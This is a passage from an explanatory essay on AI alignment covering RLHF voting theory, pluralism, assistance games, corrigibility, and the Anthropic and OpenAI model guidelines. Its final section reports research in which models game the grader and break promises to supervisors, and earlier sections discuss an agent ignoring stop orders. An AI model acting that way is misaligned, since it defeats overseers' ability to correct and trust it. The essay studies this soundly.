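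With the penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially as the temperature T falls when raters mostly compare answers that the original chatbot rarely gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but may misjudge the answers that the chatbot chooses between. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reports a more encouraging 2026 result by Oko and colleagues. Distortion grows only in proportion to 1/T if developers cap the learned scores and draw the compared answers from the original chatbot.

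Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, guarantees a distortion of at most D with or without the penalty. It replaces the single score with a game between two chatbots, each trained to give answers that raters prefer to the other's. The goal is a chatbot that no permitted rival beats more than half the time. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, this chatbot gives each answer a third of the time.

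These bounds describe worst cases. In the example with A and B at temperature 1, ordinary RLHF chose the better answer and lost nothing.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

A Borda count never ranks an answer below another that everyone likes less. Real reward models can, because they don't score each answer separately. They calculate scores from features of the answers, so changing one score changes others too. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied reward models that add up weighted features and tested them against two requirements:

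- **Pareto optimality:** a unanimous preference always stands, as in Arrow's theorem.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, it does.

They proved that the standard method fails both, as do many variants that measure errors differently. Their proof starts from three answers, which we can describe by length and number of sources. Suppose all raters add 1 point per source, but 60% also add 1 point per unit of length, while the other 40% subtract 2.

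| Answer | Length | Sources | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 | 3 | −3 | 0.54 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The longer answer wins 60% of comparisons in every pair. The best-fitting model gives an answer 0.27 points per unit of length and no points for sources, even though every rater values sources. Ge and colleagues add answers to this example until the model ranks one answer below another, even though every rater prefers the first.

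People rarely agree completely, and the proof shows that such failures can occur, not that they are common. Still, ordinary voting rules all pass the first test. Ge and colleagues designed a rule for these reward models that passes both tests, based on how many other answers each answer beats by majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that fails the two tests less often than the standard method does.

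### What the alternatives optimise

The proposed alternatives pursue different goals, so they can disagree even with perfect data. For the 60–40 example with no mistakes, they give these results:

| Approach | What it optimises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with one reward model | Average win rate against other answers | A |
| Nash learning | Win rate against the strongest rival | A |
| Maximin over groups | Value for the worst-off group | B |
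| Personal reward models | Each user's own value | A for the 60%, B for the 40% |
| Several views in one answer | Coverage of people's views | Both |

Nash learning has the best worst-case guarantee, but when there are only two answers and raters make no mistakes, it always picks the one the majority prefers. Maximin protects the minority in this case, but it requires developers to identify the groups and compare how well off they are. It could also give up a large benefit to everyone else for a tiny gain to one group.

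Some methods avoid comparing welfare by minimising the largest training error of any group. Brodkey and colleagues object that this can leave other groups far from their own best result. If one group's raters constantly disagree with one another, that group's error will be large whatever the model does, and improving the answers for other groups may not reduce the largest error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that training designed for diversity can still produce a model that gives only one answer where several were acceptable.

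A chatbot that knows something about its users can give different users different answers. Brodkey and colleagues trained a system to do this for overlapping groups, such as people of a certain age or level of coffee expertise, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Each person in the training data contributed one simulated comparison. Distortion was measured against the best single mix of coffees for each group, with lower values being better. For the group that fared worst, it averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with Nash learning, which learns from everyone's preferences. Nash learning did worse for that group than serving the four coffees at random, which gave 1.12.

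In a second test, which used AI-generated ratings of six explanations of why the sky is blue, the figures were 1.07 for the new method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random choice. The researchers picked some groups for having tastes that differed from the average, so the gains may be smaller for other groups.

Fully personal reward models need even more information. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) notes that some methods need a record of which rater made each comparison, and tries to personalise without that record. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

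A chatbot can also describe several views in one answer, adopt a view the user specifies, or vary its answers to match how common each view is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show how the last approach can mislead. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group prefer option A. A model that swaps the groups' preferences is wrong about both groups but still matches the population's 50–50 split.

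Presenting several views works well for a question about car-free streets, but an assistant that has to book one restaurant for ten people still needs a way to choose. Success is also hard to measure. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to cover several views and tests them on 60 questions. The benchmark counts a group of like-minded users as represented if their average rating of the answer is above 4. According to the paper, this criterion often favours answers that take one side over answers that present several perspectives. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding that models that represent more views tend to score somewhat lower on political neutrality.

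### Choosing the voting rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues, including Russell, argue that developers should use social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to choose how to combine feedback. They expect this to make systems fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect it to make feedback on factual questions more accurate, because a varied group is less likely to overlook something.

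In one proposal, a jury ranks the answers to each prompt, and an explicit voting rule combines the rankings before developers train a reward model. In another, a model predicts how people with different characteristics would rate an answer. Developers then combine the predictions for a sample that represents everyone the system affects, which could correct for a shortage of low-income raters.

The choice of rule can decide the outcome. In their example, 23 people rank three options:

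| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A-B-C |
| 4 | A-C-B |
| 9 | B-C-A |
| 4 | C-A-B |
| 2 | C-B-A |

C wins under Borda count, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates C for having the fewest first places, after which A beats B by 12 to 11. B wins under ranked pairs, which breaks the cycle of majorities by ignoring the narrowest one, A's victory over B. Developers can use social choice theory to learn what each rule does, but because of Arrow's theorem they still have to decide which properties to give up.

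Voting theory also usually assumes a fixed list of candidates. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recounts Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig's objection that a chatbot has a vast number of possible answers, and that the model changes as developers collect feedback. A rule with good properties for the answers people rated may lose those properties when the reward model scores new answers, as the example with sources suggests.

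Other critics question what the votes measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a rater who scored the same correct explanation 89 on one occasion and 15 on another. Such ratings may not reflect a stable preference, though both personal reward models and distributions of scores assume that one exists. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) objects that even a model trained to represent many views may drop them during a conversation and agree with its user.

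The objection about unstable ratings is easier to test, since developers can ask the same people the same question again. If 60% consistently pick A and 40% consistently pick B, the raters disagree, but if most people switch sides, a better voting rule won't help much. Asking each person more than one question also helps with the problem of preference strength. Halpern and colleagues report that if people's values follow a simple enough pattern, developers can work out how many people hold each set of values from two comparisons per person, but not from one.

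## How do present AI systems handle uncertainty about wants and about right and wrong?

Some research systems assign probabilities to what their users might want, which a chatbot that learns from ratings doesn't have to do. One of the largest tests of such a research system was in the computer game Minecraft.

### A building assistant that can't see the plan

In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, set up an assistance game in which a person builds a house and an AI assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each location in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid can hold one of nine kinds of block or stay empty. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses a point for each incorrect one.

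The assistant estimates the probability that each kind of block belongs at each location, and revises these estimates as the person builds. If a block has probability p of being right, placing it is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the assistant should place it only if p is above 50%. Even then, it may do better to wait if the person's next few moves will show whether the block is right. So the assistant also predicts the person's moves, and searches through possible sequences of both players' moves before choosing its own. The search adapts AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess.

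PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, did badly at this game. It had to learn to guess the plan and to act on its guesses at the same time, using a score that also depended on the person's moves. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant would have a reason to keep the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

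They first tested the assistants with two simulated builders, one that imitated people and one that combined imitation with planning:

| Simulated builder | Assistant | Plan completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
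| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Predicts the builder's next move | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation and planning | Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The assistant that predicts the next move resembles autocomplete tools for programmers, and the one that imitates an expert resembles a chatbot after its first stage of fine-tuning. The researchers didn't test RLHF, because a rater can hardly judge a single move, such as a step to the left, in isolation. The results therefore don't show that assistance games work better than RLHF.

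The assistant's performance depended on the simulated builder it trained with. The researchers tried eight simulated builders. Two of them pursued the plan almost optimally, one with errors like those in the noisy choice model, and assistants trained with these two did worst. These two builders finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25% and the builder that combined imitation with planning finished 26%. The researchers could check the simulated builders against recordings of real people building houses, but a model of how someone chooses a career would be much harder to check.

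Sixteen people then built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitating assistant and with an expert human helper, in random order and without knowing which helper they had. They rated each helper's helpfulness on a five-point scale, and the expert averaged 4.0, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the imitating assistant 1.7. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them. The study tests learning from behaviour, but it doesn't test whether an assistant obeys a shutdown order or how it uses questions, because the game has no off switch and the players can't talk to each other.

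### Treating a move as a signal

Corrections help only if the system interprets them correctly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, which described the robot that could build the wrong shape whatever the person did, also offers a remedy. Suppose two blocks remain. A wide shape needs both at the side, and a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the wide shape, but the robot starts by giving it a probability of 20%. The person then places a block at the side.

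Someone building the tall shape alone would also start at the side half the time, so the probability of the wide shape rises only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. The robot puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape.

Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac instead have the robot assume that the person chooses each move with the robot's reply in mind. A person who wanted the tall shape would lose nothing by putting a block on top, which fits only that shape. The robot can therefore conclude from a block at the side that the person wants the wide shape. It becomes certain after one move, whatever its prior, and the person can always get either shape. The calculation takes about as long as planning for a known goal.

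The person has to use the same convention, though. If 20% of people want the wide shape and 80% the tall one, the pair completes the right shape this often:

| Robot's assumption | Person builds as if alone | Person signals |
|---|---|---|
| Person builds as if alone | 80% | 80% |
| Person signals | 60% | 100% |

With people who don't know the convention, the new robot does worse on average, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side by chance. But those who want the wide shape now get it, whereas the old robot always overruled them. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method by calculation on this block example, so it is not yet known how readily people would learn the convention. The method also requires a separate signal for every goal, each of which the person can give without loss, and that is a lot to expect outside small tasks.

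### Asking instead of guessing

A chatbot could avoid such puzzles by asking the user. According to *AssistanceZero*, RLHF discourages this because it rewards single replies that raters like. Raters usually compare conversations that differ only in the last message, so they judge a question before seeing the better reply it could lead to. In the drinks example, asking first was better than serving coffee at once, but a rater who sees only the first reply compares a drink that is probably right with no drink at all.

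Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how developers could train a chatbot in an assistance game instead. One language model would play a user with a written task description hidden from the chatbot. The two would talk until the user ended the conversation, and a third model, also given the description, would judge whether the chatbot had done the task. Asking the user a question would raise the chatbot's score if it led to a better result. Fooling the user wouldn't help, because the judge would check the result against the description. For programming, the judge could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user, so looking for bugs the user had missed could also raise the score. The researchers propose this as future work and report no results.

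The format of a prompt can also make a model less likely to respond that more information is needed. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) examines how models judge everyday disputes, using posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. One of the forum's standard answers is that more information is needed. The models withheld a verdict mainly when they could reply freely, and didn't reliably do so when told to pick a label. This is only weak evidence about how often models request information, because the researchers put such requests in the same category as replies that gave advice without a verdict.

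A reward model could help decide when a question is worth asking if it recorded how uncertain its estimates were. Suppose 60% of comparisons favour answer A over answer B. With ten comparisons, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. With 10,000, it is almost certainly between 59% and 61%. An ordinary reward model gives A the same lead in both cases, so the chatbot learns to favour A equally strongly.

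Reward models that record the spread of raters' opinions don't solve this problem, because the spread measures how much raters disagree, not how uncertain the model is. AssistanceZero's predictions about blocks come closer to solving it, because they become more certain as the person reveals the plan.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Each of the two companies also addresses uncertainty in a published document that describes how its models should behave, and trains the models to follow it. Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), asks the company's model, Claude, to hold calibrated uncertainty about ethical and metaethical positions. Metaethical positions concern what morality is, such as whether moral truths exist independently of anyone's mind. Someone is calibrated if the claims they hold with 70% confidence turn out to be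 true about 70% of the time. Forecasters can check this against events, but nobody has a list of correct ethical answers to check against. The instruction is also in ordinary language and doesn't specify how much confidence to place in each theory or how to convert one theory's values into another's, so Claude has to weigh the theories by judgement.

Askell and colleagues also ask Claude not to undermine human oversight, even if it is confident that doing so would be right. Claude may object and decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it shouldn't deceive the people responsible for it or resist when they stop it.

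This differs from the deference in the off-switch game. Suppose an AI agent is reorganising a hospital's records when its supervisor orders it to stop. Stopping is worth 0. Continuing is worth 10 if the order is a mistake and −100 if it isn't. An agent that defers only because it is uncertain will continue once it is more than 100/110, or about 91%, sure that the order is a mistake. At 99%, the expected value of continuing is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. An agent following Anthropic's instruction should still stop, and explain why it disagrees.

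If the agent is right to be 99% sure that an order to stop is a mistake, stopping loses 8.9 on average. But suppose that when a second agent is 99% sure, such orders are mistakes only 80% of the time. Continuing is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. Both agents are equally confident, so the supervisor can't use their confidence to tell them apart. A rule that agents must stop however confident they are protects people from the second agent but loses some of the benefits of the first.

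Designs that rank shutdown above the task, such as Nayebi's, have the same aim. They build the priority into the calculation that selects each action, whereas Anthropic describes it in a document, *Claude's Constitution*, and relies on training to instil it. On the document's web page, Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude but acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect that vision. The constitution covers the general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it.

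The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, introduced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. For example, if someone who has mentioned wanting to keep old drafts asks a model to tidy a folder, the model should use that remark to interpret "tidy".

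This is close to Russell's third principle, that machines learn about people's preferences from what people do. But the user's preferences aren't the only objective. OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the new version of the Model Spec also includes a principle of cooperating with human monitoring, correction and shutdown. Both companies want models that infer what people mean and also accept correction. Anthropic also asks its models to be uncertain about ethics itself, which goes further than learning what people want, since a model could know everyone's intentions and still be unsure which are right.

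In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice, but objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. If every consideration in an example favours the same answer, the model doesn't learn how to weigh those considerations when they conflict. The robot that trained on a map without lava had the same problem. OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

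### Moral judgements under rewording

If a model's moral confidence is well founded, its verdict on a dispute shouldn't depend on details of wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this on 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum, written in the first three months of 2025. Another AI model rewrote each post in 11 ways meant to leave the moral conflict unchanged. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that the conflict was unchanged in all of them. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged who was at fault. All four models are older than the current versions of both documents, so the results don't show how well current models follow those documents.

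Models changed their verdict on identical text in 4–13% of cases, depending on the model. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range. Retelling the story from another point of view, or as a plain first-person question without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3%. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after the small edits but changed after the retellings.

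If Alice asks whether she would be wrong to read Bob's messages, a model could answer differently than if she told the same story about "a woman and her brother". Adding a few words also shifted the verdicts in predictable directions. Narrators received more blame if they added that most people thought they had overreacted, or that they had reacted that way before. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" often increased the blame too.

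Changes to the instructions affected the verdicts even more than changes to the story. In a test on 1,200 original and rewritten posts, the researchers varied the order of verdict and explanation, moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt, or left them out. The formats that required a verdict produced the same one only 67.6% of the time, and only 35.7% of verdicts stayed the same across all three formats. The second figure may overstate the inconsistency, because a model had to sort the free replies into categories, and two people who sorted a sample agreed on only 66% of them. The researchers also chose equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts, so the mix differs from the forum's.

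Some instability is reasonable, because an agent almost evenly divided between two views might reach either verdict. Verdicts did change most in ambiguous cases, especially where the model had first blamed nobody. But a calibrated agent should report that such a case is close. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead gave nearly the same verdict each time they received the same wording. A user who repeated the question to check the answer would usually get the same one, and could wrongly conclude that the case was settled.

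Models don't always recognise an ambiguous case even when "ambiguous" is one of the permitted answers. *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tests this without settling what is right, by asking small models to judge each situation from the perspective of a person whose values are described. In one case, a fire chief took wood from trees that off-duty firefighters had cut down, and later blamed a miscommunication. The person described cares about both ethical conduct in public service and forgiving honest mistakes, so the correct answer to whether punishment is acceptable is "ambiguous". A model listed ten moral considerations, used only the two that supported punishment, and answered yes.

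Lee and colleagues then trained the models to use more of the considerations they had listed. This improved their average scores, but on one set of dilemmas it made Gemma3-4B recognize doubt less and give more clear-cut answers, and its score fell from 40 to 35 out of 100.

### Pleasing the grader

Every method so far assumes that the system is trying to serve the user, or at least to follow its developer's instructions. Reinforcement learning with an automated grader may instead teach the system to seek high scores. If the grader rewards what users want, a model trying to get high scores will behave the same as one trying to serve users.

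To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

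gap = rate of single quotes if the grader prefers them − rate if users prefer them.

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The conflict between the two matters because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might infer that users share it and adopt the style to suit them. The researchers used documents rather than a prompt to state the preferences because models can recognise a prompt as a test. In one case, a model chose the users' style because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

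Across 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the grader was compared with the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little. The growth in the grader's gap was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

The researchers then replaced quotation marks with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, they swap. The model broke its promise this often:

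| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader's preference whether or not the grader valued honesty. When the grader did value honesty, the model kept its promise almost every time, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished. A test that rewarded honesty would therefore have made this model look honest.

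Højmark and colleagues tested the method on versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had each trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method usually identified whom a version had been trained to please, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests, perhaps because the original model already did. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points, while the same gap for another model, Kimi K2.5, rose only from 2 to 15.

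These results come mostly from coding tasks, and the versions of o3 had not yet had the safety training a released model would receive. But the concern extends beyond o3. The paper cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor anything the model wrote mentioned grading.

A system like the late version of o3 can be uncertain about preferences and learn about them from evidence, but those preferences are the grader's. It will ask users clarifying questions if it expects the grader to reward questions, and guess if it expects the grader to reward quick answers. More varied training may not correct this, because a system that predicts the grader well scores highly in every setting. The plan to train chatbots in assistance games has the same weakness. Using a judge that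 knows the user's task removes the chatbot's incentive to fool the user, but the chatbot could still learn to please the judge. A model that accepts shutdown only because graders reward doing so loses that reason when it believes nobody is grading.
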